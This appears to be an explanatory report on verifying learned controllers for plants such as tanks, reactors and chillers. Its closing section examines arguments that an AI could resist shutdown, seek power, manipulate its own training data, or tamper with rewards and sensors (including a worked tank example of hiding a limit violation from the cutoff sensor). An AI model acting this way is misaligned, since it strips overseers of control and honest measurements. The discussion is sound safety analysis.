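All these properties are open-loop, meaning they concern the advice for a given input. They don't guarantee that a sequence of advice will prevent collisions, which is the purpose of ACAS Xu. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran combined the networks with a simple model of the two aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight, and still found encounters that end in a collision.

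### Joining the network to a plant model

Closed-loop verification also covers the sequence of commands and plant states. In reachability analysis, the verifier starts with a range of plant states, bounds the commands the network could issue in that range, and uses a plant model to bound the states that could follow. It then repeats the calculation from the new range.

Suppose a controller with one ReLU unit sets the tank's inflow to ReLU(400 − 50*h*) cubic metres an hour, where *h* is the level in metres. The inlet can pass up to 100 cubic metres an hour, the town draws between 20 and 40, and the tank's area is 100 square metres. The level starts between 6 and 7 metres. The table compares two ways of calculating where it could be at the end of each hour.

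| Hour | Level and inflow bounded separately (m) | Level and inflow bounded together (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.10 to 7.80 | 6.60 to 7.30 |
| 2 | 5.80 to 8.55 | 6.90 to 7.45 |
| 3 | 5.40 to 9.35 | 7.05 to 7.53 |
| 4 | 5.00 to 10.15 | 7.13 to 7.56 |

Calculating the bounds on level and inflow separately combines the highest level with the largest inflow, although this controller admits the most water when the level is lowest. The error grows every hour, and by the fourth hour the analysis can't rule out an overflow. Bounding level and inflow together shows that the tank won't overflow. A proof may therefore fail because of the method of analysis, even when the controller is safe.

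The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes earlier work that computed bounds for the network and passed them to a separate tool holding the plant's equations. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) instead put the network and the plant into one calculation, so their program, CLIPPER, can track how states and commands depend on each other across time steps. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also works backwards, from a set of states to the earlier states that could lead there.

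For some plants, a proof about one time step is enough to cover all future time. If the level is anywhere between 6 and 7.6 metres, the equations for the invented controller put it between 6.6 and 7.6 metres an hour later. That is inside the original range, so the same argument applies to every later hour. This property is called forward invariance, and safety filters rely on it. Here the engineer proves it for the learned policy itself before installation, so no filter has to correct the commands. Li and colleagues use their verifier for proofs of this kind on systems too complicated for hand calculation.

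Such proofs remain limited to small plants. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER and five other tools on a standard set of 12 problems from a 2025 competition. The stated property was false in four of the problems. The other eight show what CLIPPER could certify in September 2026.

| Controlled system | State variables | Time steps | CLIPPER's time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 |
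| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 |
| TORA, an oscillating mechanical system | 4 | 20 | 0.7 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 |
| Navigation, first version | 4 | 30 | 865.1 |
| Navigation, second version | 4 | 30 | 105.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Not certified |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Not certified |

None of the other tools certified the last two either. The largest system with a proof had six state variables. CLIPPER also computed bounds for an aircraft with 12, but that was one of the problems with a false property. Docking has only four variables, yet no tool certified it, so size isn't the only difficulty. The tools have become much faster, though. On the unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while two older programs took about 66 minutes and four and a half hours.

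These methods can easily handle the water tank, with its single level, but a distillation column with hundreds of state variables is far beyond them. An engineer might still verify a simplified model of the column or one small part of it, but would then need a separate argument that nothing dangerous was left out.

### What the proof leaves out

A closed-loop proof holds for the plant model, which can differ from the real plant. In the tank example, the proof assumed that the network receives the true level. As with a safety filter, the tank can overflow if the sensor sticks at a low reading, even though the network behaves as the engineer proved it would. Further analysis of the network would not find the fault, because the fault is in the sensor.

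Even a healthy plant differs from its model in timing. The competition's plants change continuously, but Akinwande and colleagues checked versions that advance in discrete steps, and they note that the two behave differently in closed loop. A limit that holds at every step could be exceeded between steps. An engineer can allow for known errors by adding a range of disturbances to the model, as the tank example did with the town's demand. That range has to come from measurements of the plant, so the model has the same calibration problems as an ordinary simulator. If a proof about supply temperature had been based on the ETA network's model, the water would still have been 3.5 K too cold, even if the proof contained no mistakes.

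The proof also holds for only one set of weights. The verifier treats each weight as a fixed number, like the 2 in ReLU(2*x* − *y*). If retraining changes that 2 to 2.6, the invented controller can issue a setpoint of 8.6 metres, and the earlier result no longer holds. Rounding the weights to fit a small industrial computer also changes them, as does rescaling the inputs, so engineers need to verify the version they will install.

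Repeating a proof after each update is practical when the plant is small and updates are rare. The slowest successful proof in the table took less than 15 minutes, so a policy that retrains once a day could be checked each time. A policy that changes its weights after every measurement would run unverified almost all the time.

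## What changes when the controller keeps learning in service

A proof or a successful trial applies only to the policy that was analyzed or tested. How much either can be relied on a year later depends on how often the policy has changed since then and who allowed it to change.

### Who decides that the policy changes

| Arrangement | What changes without a human decision | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
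| Frozen policy | The plant, the sensors and the controller's memory of recent readings | Every change to the policy |
| Periodic retraining with approval | The same, plus the training data and the candidate policy | Whether the candidate goes into service |
| Continuous updating | All of these, plus the policy in service | The update rule and its limits, in advance |

When a controller keeps learning in service, there are many policies to examine instead of one. A policy that retrains nightly produces 365 versions a year, and one that updates every five minutes produces 105,120. A frozen policy can also behave differently from one month to the next, because its inputs change as pumps wear and sensors drift, but the policy itself stays the same.

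Approval of a retrained controller can also be weaker than it appears. BCOOLER retrained daily, and its engineers relied mainly on an average test score when deciding whether to deploy a new model. If software applies a criterion like that without human review, people have approved only the test, not the individual policies that pass it.

Operators accept these complications because plants change. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that the usual methods of tuning a PID loop must be repeated often as the system changes. A controller that retunes itself would save that work.

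### A gain that never stops rising

Control engineers have worked on self-adjusting controllers since the 1950s, under the name of adaptive control. A chemical reactor that gives off heat shows how one can fail. Let *x* be the reactor's temperature above its target, in °C. A hotter reaction gives off more heat, so a deviation grows by itself at a rate *a*. The cooling system applies a correction *u*, and a warm feed adds a constant disturbance *d*:

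$$\dot{x} = ax + u + d, \qquad u = -kx, \qquad \dot{k} = \gamma x^2$$

The engineer does not know *a*, so the last equation raises the gain *k* for as long as there is any error. Without a disturbance this works. Pick any number *k*\* larger than *a*, and define

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2\gamma}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \dot{V} = -(k^*-a)\,x^2$$

*V* can never increase, so neither the temperature nor the gain can run away. The error dies out and the gain stops rising.

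A disturbance adds the term *dx* to the rate of change of *V*, and when *x* is small this term can outweigh the other. The guarantee is gone. The temperature now settles near *d*/(*k* − *a*), which is never zero, so the gain keeps rising. Putting this value of *x* into the update rule and integrating gives

$$k \approx a + (3\gamma d^2 t)^{1/3}$$

Suppose that *a* is 1 per hour, *d* is 1°C per hour, γ is ⅓ and the gain starts at 2.

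| Time | Gain *k* | Temperature error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1.00 |
| 64 hours | 5 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 hours (6 weeks) | 11 | 0.10 |
| 2,790 hours (116 days) | 15.1 | 0.07 |

The temperature record improves in every row. But if the cooling takes six minutes to respond, a delay the equations leave out, the real loop becomes unstable at a gain of about 15.1. A three-month acceptance trial would end with some of the reactor's best temperatures so far, and the loop would fail less than a month later. Once the temperature starts to oscillate, the error grows and the update rule raises the gain even faster.

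*Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) reports the same pattern in a simulation with four adaptive parameters. Under a persistent disturbance, the controller regulated the outputs very well, but its parameters grew without bound. Operators should therefore ask what a stability guarantee covers. In *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024), Karafyllis and Krstic complain that many papers claim "global asymptotic stability" for the whole system after proving only that its variables stay bounded and its output converges.

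Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues gave the classic warning in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983). The stability proofs of the time assumed that engineers knew the structure of the plant, including its fast dynamics. Rohrs and colleagues simulated a simple plant with fast dynamics that the controller's model left out. Under a constant disturbance, the output held a steady error for a long time while the gain climbed, until the loop became unstable. A sinusoidal disturbance had the same effect at every frequency they tried.

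They found that a smaller disturbance only postpones the failure, because the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output. The same holds in the reactor equations, where halving *d* multiplies the 116 days by four, to just over 15 months. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. According to an editor's note on the 1985 journal version, the paper had prompted discussion among adaptive-control researchers for years.

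### Why smooth running teaches the controller little

Many adaptive controllers estimate the plant's parameters and compute the gain from the estimates. They can do this reliably only if the data satisfy a condition called persistent excitation. If φ is the vector of signals that the estimator uses, there must be a window length *T* and a positive number α such that, for every time *t*,

$$\int_t^{t+T} \varphi\,\varphi^{\top}\,ds \;\ge\; \alpha I$$

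In words, the signals must keep varying in enough different ways to separate the effects of the parameters.

A controller in steady operation easily violates this condition. Suppose the reactor obeys *x*′ = *ax* + *bu*, with true values *a* = *b* = 1, and the controller holds its gain at 5. Because *u* is always −5*x*, the data determine only the combination *a* − 5*b*, which is −4. The estimates *a* = −3 and *b* = 0.2 give the same value, so they fit the data perfectly. If the operator then asks for a faster response, with a combined rate of −10, the controller computes a gain of 35. The correct gain is 11, and the loop becomes unstable at gains above about 15.

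The resulting oscillation provides a lot of information about the plant, so the estimates may correct themselves and the plant may settle. Once it settles, the excitation is gone and the estimates can drift again. Engineers call these intermittent outbreaks bursting. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) attributes them to perturbations combined with a lack of persistent excitation, and says they can occur in any system that tries to identify and control a plant at the same time.

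### Dead zones, leakage and projection

*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes the standard remedies for drift. They all restrict learning, and each requires information that the designers may not have.

A dead zone stops the updates while the error is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2°C, the reactor's gain would stop rising at 6, well short of the unstable value. But if the disturbance tripled, the error would not fall to 0.2°C until the gain reached 16, and by then the loop would be unstable.

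Leakage, also called sigma-modification, adds a term that steadily pulls the gain back down:

$$\dot{k} = \gamma x^2 - \sigma k$$

With σ at 0.004 per hour, the gain settles near 5.1. If the disturbance then disappears, the error vanishes and only the leak still changes the gain. After about 17 days, the gain falls below 1, which is too low to hold the reaction. A small deviation can then grow until the error raises the gain again. A variant called e-modification makes the leak proportional to the error, so it fades as the error does.

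Projection keeps the gain within fixed bounds. A cap of 10 would keep the reactor stable for as long as the delay stayed at six minutes. But if a sticking valve doubled the delay, the loop would become unstable at a gain of about 7.2, and the cap would be too high. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses a form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics, but only for linear plants that do not change over time and whose states the controller can measure.

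*Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) notes that projection bounds may be hard to determine, and that damping or leakage terms can bias the estimates or slow their convergence. It proposes keeping the update rule unchanged and stopping adaptation once vibration is low enough, which in effect freezes the controller.

### The X-15 accident

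The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller is that of the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft. One of the three X-15s built had an adaptive flight control system called the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), this system raised its gains until the loop was on the verge of instability, then adjusted them to keep the oscillation small. It was meant to make the aircraft respond to the pilot in the same way in thick air and in almost none.

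The system flew 65 times. It damped the aircraft's motions earlier on re-entry than the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s, although pilots rated the two systems about equally in most other phases of flight. One known fault was that looseness in the mechanical controls could keep the system from sensing small motions. When it sensed no motion, its gains drifted above the stable value, and the aircraft shook briefly when it next moved. NASA also describes a flight in which electrical noise cut the gains so far that the pilot switched to manual control of the small rockets that steered the aircraft at high altitude.

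On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams died when his X-15, which had an adaptive flight controller called the MH-96, broke up. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the start of the accident to an experiment in a wingtip pod. A minute after launch, arcing in the experiment's motor drive disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams had unreliable control and misleading instruments, and ground controllers kept telling him that the flight looked good. The aircraft entered a spin and came out of it in an inverted dive. The MH-96 then began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, and the aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later.

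Barshi and colleagues attribute the final break-up to loads from these oscillations, and think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations by disengaging the adaptive system. But they say the electrical fault triggered the accident, and that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. They list the adaptive system's design as a contributing factor, along with the cockpit display and the lack of a backup instrument. Their causal factors also include management's failure to require environmental testing of the experiment.

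Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the accident the first and only one in aerospace to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. NASA did not abandon the approach. An adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket borrows from the X-15 design, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. The accident is weak evidence about slow drift, since the MH-96 changed its gains over seconds and minutes. It is better evidence that an adaptive controller needs a fallback that takes over automatically. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control of the small rockets, about a minute and a half before the oscillations began, but Barshi and colleagues conclude that he forgot.

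### The same problems in reinforcement learning

A learned policy may have thousands of parameters instead of one gain, and it gets its data from the plant it controls. If the tank controller never chooses a level below 6 metres, its records contain almost nothing about running the tank at 5 metres. Its estimates for that level can become badly wrong, with no measurements to correct them.

Records made under feedback control can also make cause and effect appear reversed. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) built a self-learning controller for hotel cooling, described in *From Data to Valves*. They first tried to make a simulator by looking up similar moments in the building's records. The old controller had opened the cooling valves when rooms were hot, so in some rooms the simulator associated open valves with heat. A policy trained in that simulator could have learned that closing a valve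 cools the room.

Deliberately trying other commands breaks this pattern, but the plant then has to carry them out. A tank controller that explored in 5 per cent of its hourly decisions would issue about 438 experimental commands a year. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that BCOOLER trained offline because exploring in a live building is expensive and dangerous. BCOOLER still explored in its live trials, but only with commands within its limits.

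Learning in service can also erase what the policy learned about rare conditions. Suppose the weight given to a day's data in training falls by 2 per cent each day. Data from a July heatwave then have about 2.6 per cent of their original weight by January, and less than a thousandth by the following July, when the policy may need them again. The policy's average error can still fall throughout the year because ordinary days dominate the average.

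The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old data with new, but replacing equipment makes some of the old data wrong. After an operator installs a larger pump, last summer's records describe the plant with its old pump, but they may be the only records of a heatwave. No forgetting rate solves this, so somebody has to tell the learning software which records the new pump has made obsolete.

### Safe exploration and its assumptions

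Safe exploration methods let a controller try new commands while keeping the plant within its limits. A common approach starts from a command known to be safe and widens the permitted range only as far as the measurements justify.

Suppose the reactor must stay below 90°C and runs at 80°C with a feed of 100 kilograms an hour. Engineers believe that each extra kilogram an hour raises the temperature by at most 0.5°C, so the controller may raise the feed to just under 120. If the temperature then settles at 84°C, the controller may use the remaining 6 degrees to add almost 12 kilograms an hour more. It can repeat this process using only the measured temperature and the 0.5°C bound, without a model of exactly how temperature depends on feed.

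That bound is the weak point. If the reaction speeds up once the feed exceeds 120, so that each extra kilogram adds a full degree, the second step takes the reactor to about 96°C. The controller must also wait for the temperature to settle before each new step, and its sensor must be accurate. The plant must not change between steps, because a fouled heat exchanger could make a previously safe feed unsafe. Exploring behind a safety filter relies on the filter's model and fallback instead of the bound, so any error in those becomes the main danger.

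Engineers often treat the old controller's usual settings as a safe starting point, which is reasonable in normal conditions. During a heatwave or with one pump out of service, however, those settings may be too close to a limit to leave room for experiments.

### A valve controller that learns every night

Ali and colleagues installed a system with three learning parts on a small computer in each of two hotels. A forecaster predicts temperatures and updates every five minutes. A reinforcement-learning controller sets how far the chilled-water valves open, and its newest version learns every night. A separate model estimates how much energy the building would have used under its old controls, and retrains every quarter.

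The forecaster rejects missing or impossible readings before learning from them. It also caps the size of each update, so one corrupt cycle can move each parameter only by a small fixed amount. A sensor stuck at a plausible temperature is more dangerous because its readings could pass the checks 288 times a day. Like the constant disturbance in the reactor, it has a small effect at every step, and these effects can accumulate.

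At 2 a.m., the controller's learning program trains a candidate policy for up to 10,000 steps on a mixture of that day's data and older records. A penalty keeps the candidate close to the policy already in use. The program then tests the candidate on data from Sundays left out of training. It measures how far the candidate's commands depart from those of the existing building controls, how well its predicted returns match the real ones, and how many of its larger departures go in the physically sensible direction. Promoting the candidate replaces a single file, and staff can undo the change by copying the old file back.

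Fixed code outside the policy limits a valve to moving 10 percentage points every five minutes. This prevents sudden jumps, but a valve could still go from shut to fully open in 50 minutes. Other code can put a unit under live control if its predicted violation rate is below 40 per cent, and takes it off live control when the measured rate reaches 60 per cent. These thresholds may be tolerable for comfort limits in a hotel, but they would be far too high for pressure limits in a gas network.

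Ali and colleagues state that the controller has never moved a valve, and they claim no energy or comfort results. Since 19 September 2026, an earlier frozen policy has computed commands for 104 units in one hotel, none of which have been carried out. The commands generally followed room temperature in the right direction, but they swung between extremes on fan-coil units, a type the policy had not trained for. The fans in these units were off in 23 per cent of cycles, though fans were always on in the training records. The energy meter was awaiting repair.

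The longest test involved only the forecaster. The engineers replayed eighteen months of a hotel's records, from September 2024 to March 2026, and the forecaster learned as it went. Its average error was between 0.16 and 0.45°C, depending on the equipment, and showed no sign of rising in the final weeks. This is good evidence that a small predictor can learn continuously without losing accuracy, at least on one building's data. The test doesn't show what happens when a learning controller's decisions change the data.

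The main evidence for the nightly controller is a replay of 60 days. In the original design, the policy's commands drifted 49 to 90 percentage points away from those of the existing building controls, so the engineers added the penalty and other corrections. They set criteria in advance for a four-week live test but have not reported its results. The old controls still move the valves, so the data also come from them, and the nightly controller has not yet had to learn from its own decisions.

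### What an update gate needs, and what it costs

An update gate is a procedure that keeps a new policy out of service until the policy has passed fixed checks and a person has approved it. It applies the same caution to infrastructure as the nightly tests do to the hotel.

Training should happen on a copy of the policy, never on the one in service. Each retrained copy gets a version number, and engineers store its weights with the data, code and settings that produced it. Without that record, nobody can reliably determine after an incident which policy was running or what it had learned from.

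The tests need a permanent set of rare cases, such as heatwaves, failed pumps and stuck sensors, that no candidate controller ever trains on. A candidate that fails any of these cases must be rejected, even if its average score is good. The tests should also include the cause-and-effect checks that BCOOLER's engineers wrote. Any formal proof must be redone for each candidate, because it may no longer hold once the weights change. A candidate that passes can first run without control of the plant, and then control it with a narrower range of commands than its predecessor had.

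Limits on how much a policy can change need a fixed reference. If the gate only compares each candidate with the previous night's policy and allows a difference of 2 percentage points, the policy can move by 60 points in a month without failing the check. Ali and colleagues also measure the distance from their starting policy. A gate should make both comparisons and require a new safety review when the total change from the starting policy exceeds a set amount.

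Rolling back to an earlier policy must not require a new decision by the learning software, and operators should rehearse the rollback. The earlier policy may also be wrong if a pump has changed since that policy was in service, so the conventional fallback controller must remain available.

Frequent updates give dangerous policies more chances to get past even good tests. Suppose that 5 per cent of candidate policies are dangerous and the tests catch 95 per cent of those. With nightly updates, about 0.9 dangerous policies a year will get through. If a month's training is no more likely than a night's to produce a dangerous candidate, monthly updates will let through about 0.03 a year, or one every 33 years.

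Delaying an update can mean forgoing better performance. When Ali and colleagues retrained their hotel energy model on a longer history, its total error on the same test period fell from 6.05 to 1.38 per cent. Suppose a controller needs two weeks of fresh data after a new pump is installed, a week of running without authority and a day for approval. The plant spends those 22 days under the fallback controller. If the learning controller normally saves 100 euros a day, the delay costs 2,200 euros, which is much less than the cost of a flooded street.

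Requiring approval for every update is a bigger drawback where conditions change faster than people can approve updates, or where the fallback controller handles the change badly. Designers can then let a few parameters, such as a correction for a fouled heat exchanger, adapt continuously within a range where engineers have shown every value to be safe, and still require approval for all other changes.

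## Whether a bounded controller can extend its own scope

An update gate covers only the changes that engineers submit to it. The scope-extension objection is that a controller could come to sense, influence or optimise more than its designers intended without anyone submitting a change. AI researchers first made this argument about far more capable machines, but here it is applied to a chiller controller.

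### The argument from instrumental goals

Steve Omohundro (2008) gave the argument its best-known form in *The Basic AI Drives*. He claimed that unless its designers took great care, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would need no goal besides chess to do this. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so actions that keep it running score better. More computing power would help it find better moves, and Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that money would pay for chess books and tutors.

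Survival and resources are instrumental goals, meaning that they help with almost any final goal, including cutting an electricity bill. The tank controller could save more if it also ran the next town's pumps, read the operators' plans and stopped anyone from disconnecting it. Barriers might not prevent this. In a talk on the paper, Omohundro said that a powerful system with a reason to modify itself would treat any barrier as a problem to work around.

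The argument assumes that some of the machine's actions affect its resources or its off switch, that the machine can learn or predict these effects, and that its objective reaches far enough into the future to count the benefit. Ordinary chess programs meet none of these conditions, which is why they have beaten every human player for years without resisting shutdown. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, goes further, arguing that a program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined, so a chess program by definition cannot step outside chess. This is convincing for a program that searches over moves on a simulated board, but less so for a machine whose score depends on physical equipment, because the equipment can respond to things that nobody put in the search space.

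### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the argument into mathematics. They describe the world as a finite set of states, with a reward for each, and define the power of a state *s* as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here *V*\* is the best return the machine can get from *s* under the reward function *R*, and the average is over many reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the current state, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the machine can never leave has a power of ½. A state where the machine can stay or move to one other state and remain there has a power of ⅔, the expected value of the larger of two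 random numbers. With *n* states to choose from in this way, the power is *n*/(*n* + 1), so more options mean more power.

Turner and colleagues count reward functions to find out what optimal policies tend to do. Suppose a machine can settle permanently in one of three states (shutdown, low tank or high tank). There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to these states. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other four. With twelve alternatives to shutdown, the best policy would avoid it in 12 cases out of 13. More generally, for any given state where the machine can settle permanently, a policy that maximises average reward over unlimited time ends up elsewhere under most rearrangements of any reward function.

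The proof assumes that the number of states is finite, that the machine observes the state fully, and that its policy is optimal. The larger set of options must also contain a copy of the smaller one. The shutdown result further assumes that the machine maximizes average reward, which ignores anything temporary, and that its own actions can avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They only conjecture that such policies would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

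For a plant, the weakest step in the argument is from "most reward functions" to the one that engineers chose. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a machine maximises its own reward, not rearrangements of it. He also shows that the count of reward functions depends on how the modeller defines the states. If the modeller replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. The tank has this ambiguity too. An engineer could model "disconnected" as one state or as every level the tank might have under the PID loop, and the choice would change the count without changing the plant.

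Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the claim that power is a convergent goal. He concludes that there is some truth in it, but that ranking a machine's options by power sometimes requires knowing its final goals. He argues that the claim predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A machine that can only choose between water temperatures has almost no chance of that.

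*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a follow-up paper, drops the theorem's assumption that policies are optimal. It finds similar tendencies in many decision procedures that are merely retargetable, which roughly means that changing a parameter can steer them towards different outcomes. Defenders of narrow controllers therefore can't dismiss the result on the grounds that no trained policy is optimal, although Turner, on his website TurnTrout, now calls the focus on optimal policies misleading for alignment. The better defence is that a plant controller has very little power within reach.

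### The argument applied to a chiller controller

None of BCOOLER's 12 commands operated the switch that gave it control. Its neural networks predicted power use and sensor readings, and had no variable for the operators' opinion of it or for the computer network. If two commands would have used the same power but provoked different reactions from the staff, BCOOLER would have scored them equally. Every step of the argument from instrumental goals therefore fails for BCOOLER.

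BCOOLER did have one indirect connection to the switch, because the building management system took control away when BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount. BCOOLER planned only 15 minutes ahead, but a controller with a longer horizon could learn that some commands lead to disconnection. Whether it would avoid those commands depends on how the training software counts costs after disconnection. Suppose running the tank costs 3 euros an hour and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The return from staying connected is −3/(1 − 0.99), or −300. If the software stops counting costs when the fallback controller takes over, the return after disconnection is 0, so the best policy is to break a limit and get disconnected as soon as possible.

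Now suppose an engineer adds a bonus of 5 euros for every hour of operation. The cheapest way to run the tank while connected stays the same, but staying connected is now worth +200 euros, so the policy will avoid disconnection. Neither this result nor the previous one follows from the goal of saving electricity. A sensible design keeps counting the electricity bill after the fallback controller takes over. If that controller costs 3.30 euros an hour, disconnection is worth −330 euros, and staying connected is only 30 euros better. The learning controller can earn those 30 euros by keeping the plant within its limits, as the designers want. The danger is that it could also earn them by preventing a violation from registering on the sensor that triggers the switch.

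Another part of the argument also applies, but it is harmless here. When evening prices are uncertain, a half-full tank leaves more options than a full one, because the controller can fill it if water is cheap or draw on it if water is expensive. A far-sighted policy will often keep such a reserve, which is good practice in a waterworks even though it counts as power-seeking in Turner and colleagues' sense.

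A controller may extend its scope even if it cannot plan to. Gaining new actuators or network access is the most obvious way and the easiest to prevent. BCOOLER, for example, outputs only 12 numbers, which cannot open a network connection unless another program treats them as more than numbers. The other ways are harder to block because they work through commands the controller is allowed to issue, or through the people who set its limits.

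### Influence over later data and rewards

A controller that learns in service affects its own future training data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study when a learning system comes to exploit this. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, as intended, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

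"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. The usual way to hide one is to make the learner short-sighted, as BCOOLER was, so that later effects don't count toward its reward. The paper tests whether this works with a small game in which a learner plays repeatedly against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next move. A learner that counts only the present reward should therefore never cooperate, even though always cooperating averages 0 points per move and never cooperating averages −½.

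Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the surviving learners often cooperated instead. Although no individual learner had looked ahead, selection had favoured those that happened to make their own future easier.

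Plant operators run selection processes too. Suppose a version of the tank controller saves 100 euros of electricity a week by keeping the level low, but sets off 20 low-level alarms a week, each with a 10-euro deduction. It scores 100 euros a week lower than a cautious version that saves nothing and causes no alarms. After two weeks, the staff are tired of the alarms and lower the threshold. The alarms drop to two a week, and the version now scores 80 euros a week higher than the cautious one. A learner that counts only one week would reject it, but a manager who compares totals after a 13-week quarter would see a gain of 680 euros and choose it. The version has changed how the staff measure its performance, although neither the staff nor the controller intended this.

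In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, a simple Q-learning algorithm with a discount factor of zero also cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five, even without selection. It usually repeated its last move, so its records mostly paired cooperation with the good situations that earlier cooperation had produced. The same confusion of cause and effect made open valves appear to heat hotel rooms in Ali and colleagues' data. A discount factor of zero in the configuration file therefore does not prove that a controller ignores the future.

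Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates learners among several copies of the environment so that each one's investments benefit whichever learner comes next. In the simple tests, this brought the unwanted behaviour close to the ordinary level, though with a small population and very frequent selection the learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not work in a simulated news recommender. The selected systems there changed their audience more than the ordinary ones only once their accuracy exceeded 60 per cent, so finding no problem in a mediocre controller is little evidence that a better one will be safe.

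BCOOLER's trials happened to include a similar protection, because BCOOLER and the conventional rules controlled the same plant on alternate days. Any benefit that lasted for weeks went to both controllers about equally, so it would have been hard for a version of BCOOLER to win the comparison by making lasting changes to the plant. An operator who gives the learning controller permanent control loses both the comparison and this protection.

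A controller might also interfere with its reward. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, lists three forms of reward tampering: rewriting the code that computes the reward, influencing the people whose judgements train it, and manipulating its inputs. Omohundro's chess robot could manipulate an input if its goal were to maximise the number in its win counter, since it could increase the number without playing or changing its goal. A tank controller that only sends a setpoint can't edit its reward code or a stored number, but it could still manipulate an input if a permitted command affects the sensor more than what the sensor is supposed to represent. For example, if one air vent in a building blows straight at the thermostat, a controller could most easily get a good temperature reading by opening that vent and leaving the rest of the room warm.

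BCOOLER came fairly close to tampering with its sensors when a disagreement between two temperature sensors let it save energy by running a chiller warmer, although it did not alter either one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes design principles that together remove the incentive to tamper with the reward function or its inputs. In a plant, the cheapest partial safeguard is a second meter that engineers read but the reward never uses, so they can tell that something is wrong if the reward improves and that meter's reading does not.

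### Physical channels that nobody listed

The best evidence that a simple optimiser can find an unplanned channel comes from electronics. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal. An evolutionary algorithm rearranged the connections among ten transistors on a real circuit board, measured each arrangement's output, and bred new arrangements from the best. Designers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, but the board had none.

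Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds each measurement lasted. Nobody had given the circuits a radio receiver or programmed the algorithm with any information about radio waves, but the printed tracks on the board served as an aerial.

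Outside influences other than radio also affected the circuits. Some circuits from earlier experiments stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope used to observe them, because it had been their electrical path to ground. Some of the oscillators failed when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, even though the power supply was heavily filtered. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30 per cent.

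This is a serious problem for the claim that a program's goal cannot reach beyond its search space. The algorithm searched only settings for the board's switches. It found the radio because it scored each setting on real hardware, which responded to its surroundings. The extension was still limited, because the circuits came to sense something new while the algorithm's scoring method and available switches stayed the same.

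Plants also have unlisted channels. A valve that closes fast sends a pressure wave into pipes that no model includes. A pump's power draw depends on pressure in the mains, so it carries information about demand in districts the controller has no data from. A building's cooling load shows roughly how many people are inside. A controller trained on such readings may learn to use information that its designers meant to withhold.

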